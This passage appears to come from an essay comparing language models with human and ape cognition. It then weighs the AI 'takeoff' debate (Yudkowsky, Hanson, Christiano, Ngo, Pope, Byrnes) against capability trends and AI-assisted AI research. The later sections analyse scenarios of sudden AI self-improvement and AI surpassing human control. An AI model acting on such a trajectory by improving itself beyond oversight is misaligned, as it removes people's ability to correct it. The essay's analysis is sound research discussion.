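Every puzzle discussed so far has an answer its designer already knew, so new mathematics is a better test of whether a system trained on text can go beyond that text. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems with known answers, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. The following month, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), they include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in geometry.

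Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. A Lean check is strong evidence that a proof has no gaps, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the title and judge whether the result was new and worth proving. The number of manuscripts is therefore a poor measure of the achievement.

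If even a few of the important results hold up, it is hard to argue that these systems only repeat conclusions they have read. But training on text may not fully explain the results, because reasoning models are also trained on problems with checkable answers, which are plentiful in mathematics. The results are therefore stronger evidence that a network can learn to reason than that it can learn this by predicting text alone.

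### Nested sentences

Chomsky and his collaborators think that people can build nested sentences because they are born with an operation called Merge. Transformers have no such operation built in. In 2022, Yair Lakretz, Stanislas Dehaene and their colleagues tested eight transformers on sentences with one clause inside another, where each verb had to agree with its noun. The models were nearly perfect when the inner noun and verb were close together. With three more words between the two, the models did worse than chance and worse than people.

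Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, pointed out that the people had received instructions and practice but the models had not. When he added a few example sentences before each question, a large model did better than the people had. It also handled deeper nesting than anyone had tested in humans. Unequal preparation had made the models look incapable, a problem that psychologists who test apes would recognise.

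More recently, the linguist Gašper Beguš and his colleagues tested whether models could analyse nested sentences by having them draw each sentence's structure and add another layer of nesting. Most did poorly, but OpenAI's o1 did well. It also worked out the sound rules of small languages the researchers had made up, so it can't have copied that analysis from a textbook.

These results show that a network can learn to handle nesting from examples, without any part designed for grammar. Chomsky's supporters have two replies. The first is that a network this flexible could learn any system of rules, including ones no human language has, so its success explains nothing about human language. Julie Kallini and her colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small models on distorted versions of English, for instance with the words shuffled or with markers placed by counting words. The models learned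 these less readily than real English, so their learning is somewhat biased toward the kinds of rules human languages have. The second reply is that children learn from far less language than these networks do.

### A child's words and a model's words

By the age of twelve, a child has probably heard fewer than 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many.

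The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, measures how much a model can learn from at most 100 million words. Much of the training text is speech to children, film dialogue and simple writing. In the first year, the best entries scored higher on the competition's tests than models trained on trillions of words. Many of the tests involve choosing which of two sentences is grammatical. Training on easy sentences first, as one might for a child, mostly didn't help.

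This is the best evidence from AI that a child may not need an inborn grammar, but it has limits. The early winners went through the same text many times, which no child does, and the organisers later allowed only ten passes. Choosing the better of two sentences is also much easier than holding a conversation. On tests of simple knowledge about the world, models of this size have done only a little better than guessing. Grammar therefore seems to need much less data than the knowledge and reasoning that make large models impressive.

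Children also see and touch the things people talk about, and they can ask questions. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and his colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and sound from a camera that one child had worn between the ages of six months and two years. It learned to match a number of common words to pictures, including pictures of some objects it hadn't seen in the video. This suggests that some word meanings can be learned from ordinary experience without special machinery. However, the network learned far less than the child, and 61 hours is only about 1 per cent of the child's waking life over that period.

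Children don't start from nothing either. If Zador is right about inherited wiring, part of what a model learns from its trillions of words may correspond to what children are born with. But the genome carries no information about English or chess, so inheritance can't explain all of the difference.

### What kind of thing is a language model?

The simplest account is that scale was enough. Engineers trained larger networks of much the same design on more text, and the networks gained abilities that nobody had designed. This is what Cantlon and Piantadosi would expect. But the design may have mattered too. Webb and colleagues, like Hummel and Heaton, suggest that the way a transformer relates the parts of its input may help it bind roles to fillers. If so, engineers had already built in part of what Penn and colleagues think apes lack, and enlarging the network only made it useful.

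Training may also have produced a symbol-like mechanism inside the network. Yukang Yang, Taylor Webb and their colleagues reported evidence of one in 2025. Some parts of a model turned specific words into abstract placeholders, such as "first item" and "second item". Other parts found the pattern among the placeholders, and a third group turned the predicted placeholder back into a word. Researchers test whether such a part causes an answer by running the model on two prompts that follow different rules. They copy the part's activity from the first run into the second and check whether the answer changes to fit the first rule.

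*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) traces a circuit of this kind in the small model Qwen 3-4B as the number of examples in the prompt rises from one to ten. It also applies the method to letter-string problems. In one type, the first of three letters had to move back one place in the alphabet and the last stayed the same. After two examples, another small model, Gemma, always got the last letter right but got the first right only 24 per cent of the time. This fits Webb's view that models often have trouble with the alphabet rather than the analogy, though copying an unchanged letter is easy.

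If this mechanism is as general as its discoverers hope, each side in the dispute about human minds is partly right. Relational reasoning would need something like symbols, as Penn and his co-authors argue, but a large enough general learner could develop them without anyone designing them. That would make Penn's inference that a bigger brain alone is unlikely to produce such a system look much weaker. So far, the evidence comes only from very simple rules. Larger vision models also became sensitive to the regularity of four-sided figures without built-in symbols, but nobody knows whether they did it in a similar way.

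In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that these models resemble writing, print, markets and bureaucracies rather than minds. All of these let people use information that others have gathered. A reader can learn a lot from a library, but that doesn't make the library intelligent. On this view, the success of language models is evidence for the power of cumulative culture, because so much ability could be drawn from what people had already written.

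The view that AI models get their abilities from human culture explains well why they know so much and why their skills mirror ours. It explains their new proofs less well. Novelty alone doesn't make a system a mind, since a market can also produce something no participant intended, such as a price. But unlike a market, a system that solves a problem someone has just posed, checking its own attempts and trying again, is doing at least part of what we mean by reasoning, even if it learned how from culture.

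Richard Sutton thinks language models lack the most important parts of intelligence. In his 2025 conversation with Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they learn to mimic what people say rather than to predict what will happen in the world, and that they have no goal to make one action better than another. Animals learn throughout their lives from the consequences of what they do. He was not persuaded by the argument that imitation gives a system a good starting point for learning from experience.

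The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy answered Sutton a few weeks later, also on Patel's podcast. He agreed that language models aren't like animals and called them ghosts, because they come from imitating documents people put on the internet. But he didn't think engineers could build an animal from scratch, because nobody knows how to rerun evolution. He described training on text as a crude, practical substitute for evolution, since it gives a network a starting point for learning other things.

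Sutton's objection was strongest against models that only predicted text. Models that practise on problems with checkable answers do learn from consequences, using methods he helped to develop. His point about continual learning has held up better. Webb and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 could use a story about a general to solve a medical problem, but went back to its earlier answer once the story was no longer in its context. Current systems can keep notes, but their networks generally don't change as they work, whereas a person who solves a problem remembers it and is slightly better prepared for the next one.

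Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, think the main things chatbots lack are a body and, apparently, self-awareness. They also conclude that human intelligence can't differ in kind from that of many animals, since those animals have every ingredient of our greatest achievements except complex language. That exception is too large for the argument to work, because anyone who thinks language depends on a mechanism only humans have would accept this premise and draw the opposite conclusion.

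### Removing the human text

Most of these accounts predict much the same behaviour from a system trained on human writing, so testing such systems on more puzzles won't distinguish between the accounts. A system that reached the same abilities without human text would be much more informative. Programs have learned board games through self-play, but people supplied the rules, and what the programs learned didn't help with other tasks.

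Mondorf and colleagues take a small step towards such a test. Besides testing language models, they trained two networks from scratch on puzzle grids alone. One of these, VARC, treats the grids as pictures and averaged 18 per cent on the new puzzles, against 63 per cent for the best language model. It did better on puzzles about "inside and outside", where it scored 39 per cent and beat a language model with about 120 billion parameters. It scored almost zero on puzzles about order. A network can evidently learn some spatial relations without language. But people chose the concepts and wrote the program that generated the training puzzles, so even VARC learned from human ideas.

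A better experiment would put a network in a simulated world where it could see, move and handle objects, and perhaps meet other networks like itself, but would never encounter human language or puzzles. Researchers would then give it the tests they give apes, such as matching one pair of objects to another by their relation, or closing four pairs of brackets in the right order. If a larger network passed where a smaller one of the same design failed, that would directly support the capacity theory. If networks of every size failed until engineers added a way to bind roles to fillers, that would favour the theory of Penn and his co-authors. If networks succeeded only after generations of them had taught one another, that would favour the cultural theory.

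Researchers could also withhold only part of the record, for example by training a model on text from before an important discovery and testing whether it makes the discovery from the evidence available at the time. Success would be hard to reconcile with the view that models only give people access to what others have found. Researchers could also remove explicit comparisons from the training text, as far as possible, and check whether the symbol-like circuit still forms. If it does, the network probably didn't get its ability to compare relations from comparisons people had already made.

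## Does the rise of humans predict a sudden jump in AI?

Chimpanzees and people have similar brains, but people have vastly more power over the world. If a modest change to an ape's brain made that difference, a modest change to an AI system might take it from a useful tool to something far more capable than people, perhaps within months or even days. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued this in 2008 in a long blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). People who discuss this call the period in which AI overtakes human ability "takeoff", and they disagree about whether it will be sudden.

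### One improvement leading to another

In one post, Yudkowsky imagines two observers arguing about early humans, who have so far made only hand axes. The sceptic argues that chimpanzees should be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas because they share 95 per cent of their genome with these humans. Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake when they expect the effects of AI to grow in proportion to improvements in its design. He doesn't claim to know why such a small genetic difference mattered so much, but he guesses that one improvement led to another: understanding others helped our ancestors understand themselves, which made language possible, and language led to politics, which favoured anyone who could outwit a rival.

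Yudkowsky developed the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a paper on how much extra ability a mind gains from extra investment in it. Big brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection enlarges them only while the benefit outweighs the extra energy used. Human ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years. Yudkowsky infers that the returns from further growth were not falling off sharply, and that an AI able to redesign itself could use each gain to help make the next.

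The fossils support his premise, since relative brain size rose faster in later species. But selection for a better brain depends on how many more descendants it leaves, which varies with rivals and with how much there is to learn. As a group's stock of techniques grows, the same improvement in copying becomes more useful. Among rivals trying to outwit each other, even a tiny advantage may matter a lot. The growth of the brain therefore shows that the benefits of larger brains continued to outweigh their drawbacks, but it doesn't show that each enlargement added as much ability as the last.

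### Hanson's thousands of small insights

Hanson attributes the human advantage mainly to culture, which many people built up over time. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, likewise credit the sharing of information over generations. If they are right, a clever machine working alone would be in much the same position as a clever person working alone.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those tools to build even better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a small group could ever improve its own tools fast enough to leave everyone else behind, this one should have had a good chance, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thinks this happened because a few key insights are rarely enough, and most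 tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson also argued that chimpanzees never caught up because useful genes hardly ever cross between species, so a genetic improvement in the human brain could spread only through human descendants. Farming and industry could also spread by imitation, so their inventors gained less of a lead. Hanson expected improvements in AI to spread in the same way. Yudkowsky replied that a computer mouse is nothing like a bigger prefrontal cortex, and that people couldn't install an AI's better algorithm in their own heads.

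However, other AI developers could install it in their machines, and several companies now have models of similar ability. This supports Hanson's view that one AI system would not far surpass all the others. Yudkowsky's reply is still good if the worry is that AI systems in general will far surpass people.

### Gains that evolution left unused

The AI researcher Paul Christiano answered the chimpanzee argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He expects AI to transform the economy quickly but continuously, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output currently doubles about every 25 years, so a four-year doubling would mean annual growth had risen from under 3 per cent to about 19 per cent. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano still gives a sudden takeoff about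 a one in three chance.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, quotes Christiano's reply at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Christiano argues that natural selection in chimpanzees did not favour technology or the accumulation of culture. Even a human ancestor who passed on knowledge gained little from it, because most of the benefit went to others. Simple changes that would have made apes much better at these things could therefore go unused for a very long time. Once conditions changed and such abilities became advantageous, evolution could produce these easy improvements in quick succession. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start. They can be expected to make each easy improvement when it becomes available, so few would be left to arrive all at once.

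Alexander compares evolution to a company that spends years designing better and better products without a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales explode overnight, but only because the company had neglected something obvious.

A simplified calculation shows why the order of improvements matters. Suppose a species' achievements equal its general ability multiplied by its skill at sharing knowledge, and that both start at 1. If general ability doubles seven times while sharing stays the same, achievements rise slowly to 128. If sharing then also doubles seven times in a short period, achievements rise quickly to 16,384. If both had risen together, achievements would have quadrupled seven times and reached the same level with no leap at the end.

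In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a record of their later discussion, Yudkowsky accepts that AI's progress should look somewhat different from evolution's because developers are aiming for general ability. But he thinks evolution still shows that a small change to an ape's design can make a huge range of abilities possible, regardless of which ones selection favoured. Selection can add only a few genes at a time, yet brains that had evolved for chipping flint and outwitting other people turned out to be capable of building nuclear plants. He also doubts that inventions usually have predecessors that are nearly as good. For example, he knows of no cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and handled 10 per cent as many transactions.

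Yudkowsky is right that such a shortcut must exist, but Christiano already assumes this. He doubts that developers would leave the shortcut unused until the rest of the machine was highly capable. In the calculation above, both histories contain the same improvements in a different order. To argue for a leap in AI, Yudkowsky needs to show that the decisive change does almost nothing until it is complete, or until everything else is in place. The first atomic bomb was like that, since a bomb that falls just short of a chain reaction is nearly useless. Ngo mentions evidence from the research group AI Impacts that sudden jumps are rare in other technologies.

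### Would simple changes to a chimpanzee have been enough?

Ngo points out that Christiano's reply depends on two claims. He gives a 50 per cent chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 per cent chance that people will continually pursue all the simple but powerful improvements to their AI systems. If the claims are independent, the chance that both are true is only 15 per cent. Ngo stresses that these numbers are very rough, and says that writing about the question moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

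He considers three possible reasons why apes never developed advanced culture:

| Main reason | Ngo's probability |
|---|---|
| Culture isn't very useful to an animal with an ape's other abilities | 40% |
| Culture would be useful, but selection didn't directly favour it | 45% |
| Culture is too complex for an animal with an ape's other abilities | 15% |

Culture might be of little use to apes because they make too many errors when copying each other. When copying is already accurate, a small improvement can halve the errors and so double the number of techniques a group keeps. Culture could therefore suddenly become valuable even if selection had always favoured it.

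Christiano explains the sudden rise of humans by saying that selection didn't favour culture. This is plausible because language needs both a speaker and a listener, and the listener risks being deceived. But many animals have evolved to help their relatives, and culture could have started within families too. Ngo nevertheless finds it fairly plausible that a few thousand years of selective breeding could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills. If he is wrong about that, even a breeder who had wanted a civilisation from the beginning would probably have seen a long wait and then a leap.

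On the second claim, Ngo notes that AI researchers have overlooked important ideas before. Many dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early type in their book *Perceptrons*. Developers also choose the task a network is trained on, but the training process determines its inner workings. If they train on whatever is easiest to measure and hope for broader skills, they may miss useful abilities for some of the same reasons that evolution did. Delay could make the eventual jump bigger, because an idea found late can immediately run on much more powerful computers.

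These are good reasons to expect some surprises, but Ngo's 30 per cent applies to a stricter claim than Christiano's argument needs. Developers don't have to find every simple improvement, as long as they don't miss a huge number of them. They also don't have to be especially clever, because customers will pay for an AI system that is slightly more useful than the last, whereas natural selection did not favour apes for being close to developing culture.

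### Knowledge that died with its owner

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that the human jump has a specific cause that AI development doesn't share. He uses "sharp left turn" to mean a sudden, broad gain in AI ability. An animal learns throughout its life, he says, but nearly everything it learns dies with it because only genetic changes reach the next generation. Human culture removed this limit by letting children start from what their parents had learned.

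Pope illustrates the effect with rough numbers. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the culture, culture changes about 100,000 times as fast as genes. The leap could then have come from keeping an enormous amount of learning that had previously been lost, without any sudden improvement in individual brains.

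AI developers don't waste learning on that scale. They put most of their computation into training one large model, instead of training millions of small ones and deleting them. They usually train each new model from scratch, but because it uses far more computation than the last, reusing the old model's training would save little. Pope also cites OpenAI's report that it could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computation or less.

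Pope is convincing about why culture changes faster than genes, but less so about why only humans benefited so much. Chimpanzees and bumblebees can also learn from others what they don't work out alone, but their technology hasn't taken off. Something must have carried humans past a threshold those animals haven't reached, and Pope doesn't explain what it was or how abrupt the change was. He also concludes that once we understand the human jump, we have no reason to mention evolution when forecasting AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that the same standard would rule out almost every historical comparison.

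Current AI models generally don't learn as they work, so they have a smaller version of the bottleneck. If thousands of copies could permanently share what each learned, their abilities might improve quickly. The gain would probably be smaller than the jump from genes to culture, because developers can already use records of a model's work to train later ones.

Pope accepts that a fast takeoff could happen in other ways. AI systems might speed up AI research, or seek out new data that gives them new skills, for instance by running their own biology experiments. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture and easier to study in advance, since researchers can already experiment with early versions of both.

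### A new algorithm modelled on the brain

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's learning methods might work in machines, expects a sudden change for a different reason. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that general AI will come from a new kind of learning algorithm, similar to the one in the human cortex, and not from scaling up language models. He cites the brain as evidence that such an algorithm exists, because people learn to drive, program computers and design rockets, none of which evolution could have prepared them for.

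Byrnes thinks language models became useful early because they learned to imitate people. An algorithm that had to work everything out from its own experience wouldn't have that advantage, so it might look like a toy until it could understand the world for itself. He guesses that it would then take at most 30 more person-years of research for it to surpass people. He also expects the algorithm to need surprisingly little computing power, in which case there would already be enough computers to run a great many copies.

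This scenario avoids Christiano's objection, because customers can't reward small improvements in something that isn't yet useful. But the scenario depends on the algorithm being simple and its early versions being nearly worthless. If Anthony Zador is right that animals learn quickly because of wiring they inherit, copying the cortex's learning rule might not be enough. Developers could also combine an immature version with a language model, which might make it useful sooner and spread the gains over a longer period. The progress of language models since 2025 is some evidence against Byrnes's claim that they are a dead end, but hardly any against his claim that something better exists.

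### The pace of progress so far

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. It estimates both how capable each model is and how hard each test is, so researchers can compare models that took different tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

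| Measure | Earlier value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, best score | 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| METR's 50 per cent time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, March 2023) | at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated March 2026) |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that its model Claude "leads" | under 1 per cent (February 2026) | 26 per cent (August 2026) |

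In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data up to September 2026, found a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra, the rate was about 16 points a year. Progress therefore sped up once, in 2024, and has been roughly steady since.

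Time horizons have grown exponentially. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that they have doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time closer to four months. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't tell whether the newest models are on the trend or far above it. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

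A long horizon may partly reflect reliability. If a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate of r per hour of human work, it completes a task of t hours with probability e^(−rt), and its horizon is 0.69/r hours. A horizon of 16 hours corresponds to about four fatal mistakes per hundred hours. Halving that rate doubles the horizon, so a model that learned to catch nearly all its own mistakes could soon handle tasks that take months, without any other new ability.

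### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Yudkowsky thinks takeoff will be sudden mainly because AI will improve itself. Christiano replies that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, and the evidence so far fits his description. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that the share of research Claude leads had also risen. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind that share.

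OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

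Writing more code doesn't speed up research by the same amount. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised software developers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but new releases by only 30 per cent. Researchers also have to choose good questions and wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. This may be why Epoch's index didn't rise noticeably faster in 2026 even though Claude's share of the work grew so much. Alternatively, AI's help may be offsetting the increasing difficulty of finding improvements.

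### What a steady index could miss

AI's record since 2023 is evidence against one version of the chimpanzee analogy, in which AI remains nearly useless until it crosses a threshold. According to Sherwood News, OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. Customers paid this much for models that still lacked important human abilities. World output hasn't come close to doubling in four years, so Christiano's central prediction is untested. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he expected economic growth to stay on its usual path until AI abruptly ended it, so normal growth isn't evidence against his view either.

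The index's steady growth makes it unlikely that any publicly tested model has made a huge, across-the-board leap since 2024, but it is much weaker evidence against sudden jumps in individual skills. Scores on a single test tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they near 100 per cent. On the standard harness, the best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from almost zero to over 60 per cent in six months, while the index stayed close to its trend. If AI performance on a dangerous or valuable task follows a similar curve, people may go from having no AI that can do it to having many within a year.

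AI could also have large effects without a break in the trend. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper, but the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. Another of his posts, *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, describes a forecast by Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Progress in that forecast is continuous, but three years would give governments very little time to adapt.

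Human evolution shows that a measure can rise smoothly and still miss the most important change. Our ancestors' relative brain size rose gradually within each species, but someone tracking it could not have used it to predict writing or the steam engine, because those depended on knowledge building up outside the brain. Epoch's index could similarly fail to capture gains in AI systems' power if those gains came mainly from sharing what they learned or working together in large numbers.

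How much warning the index would give depends on the cause of the jump. If AI were making AI research much faster, the index's slope should increase over several successive models, unless a company kept its best models private. The steady slope up to September 2026 is therefore reasonable evidence that no such acceleration had yet reached the models Epoch could test. An algorithm like the one Byrnes describes might not appear on the index until it was close to surpassing people, because nobody would run the tests used for leading models on a toy version of it.
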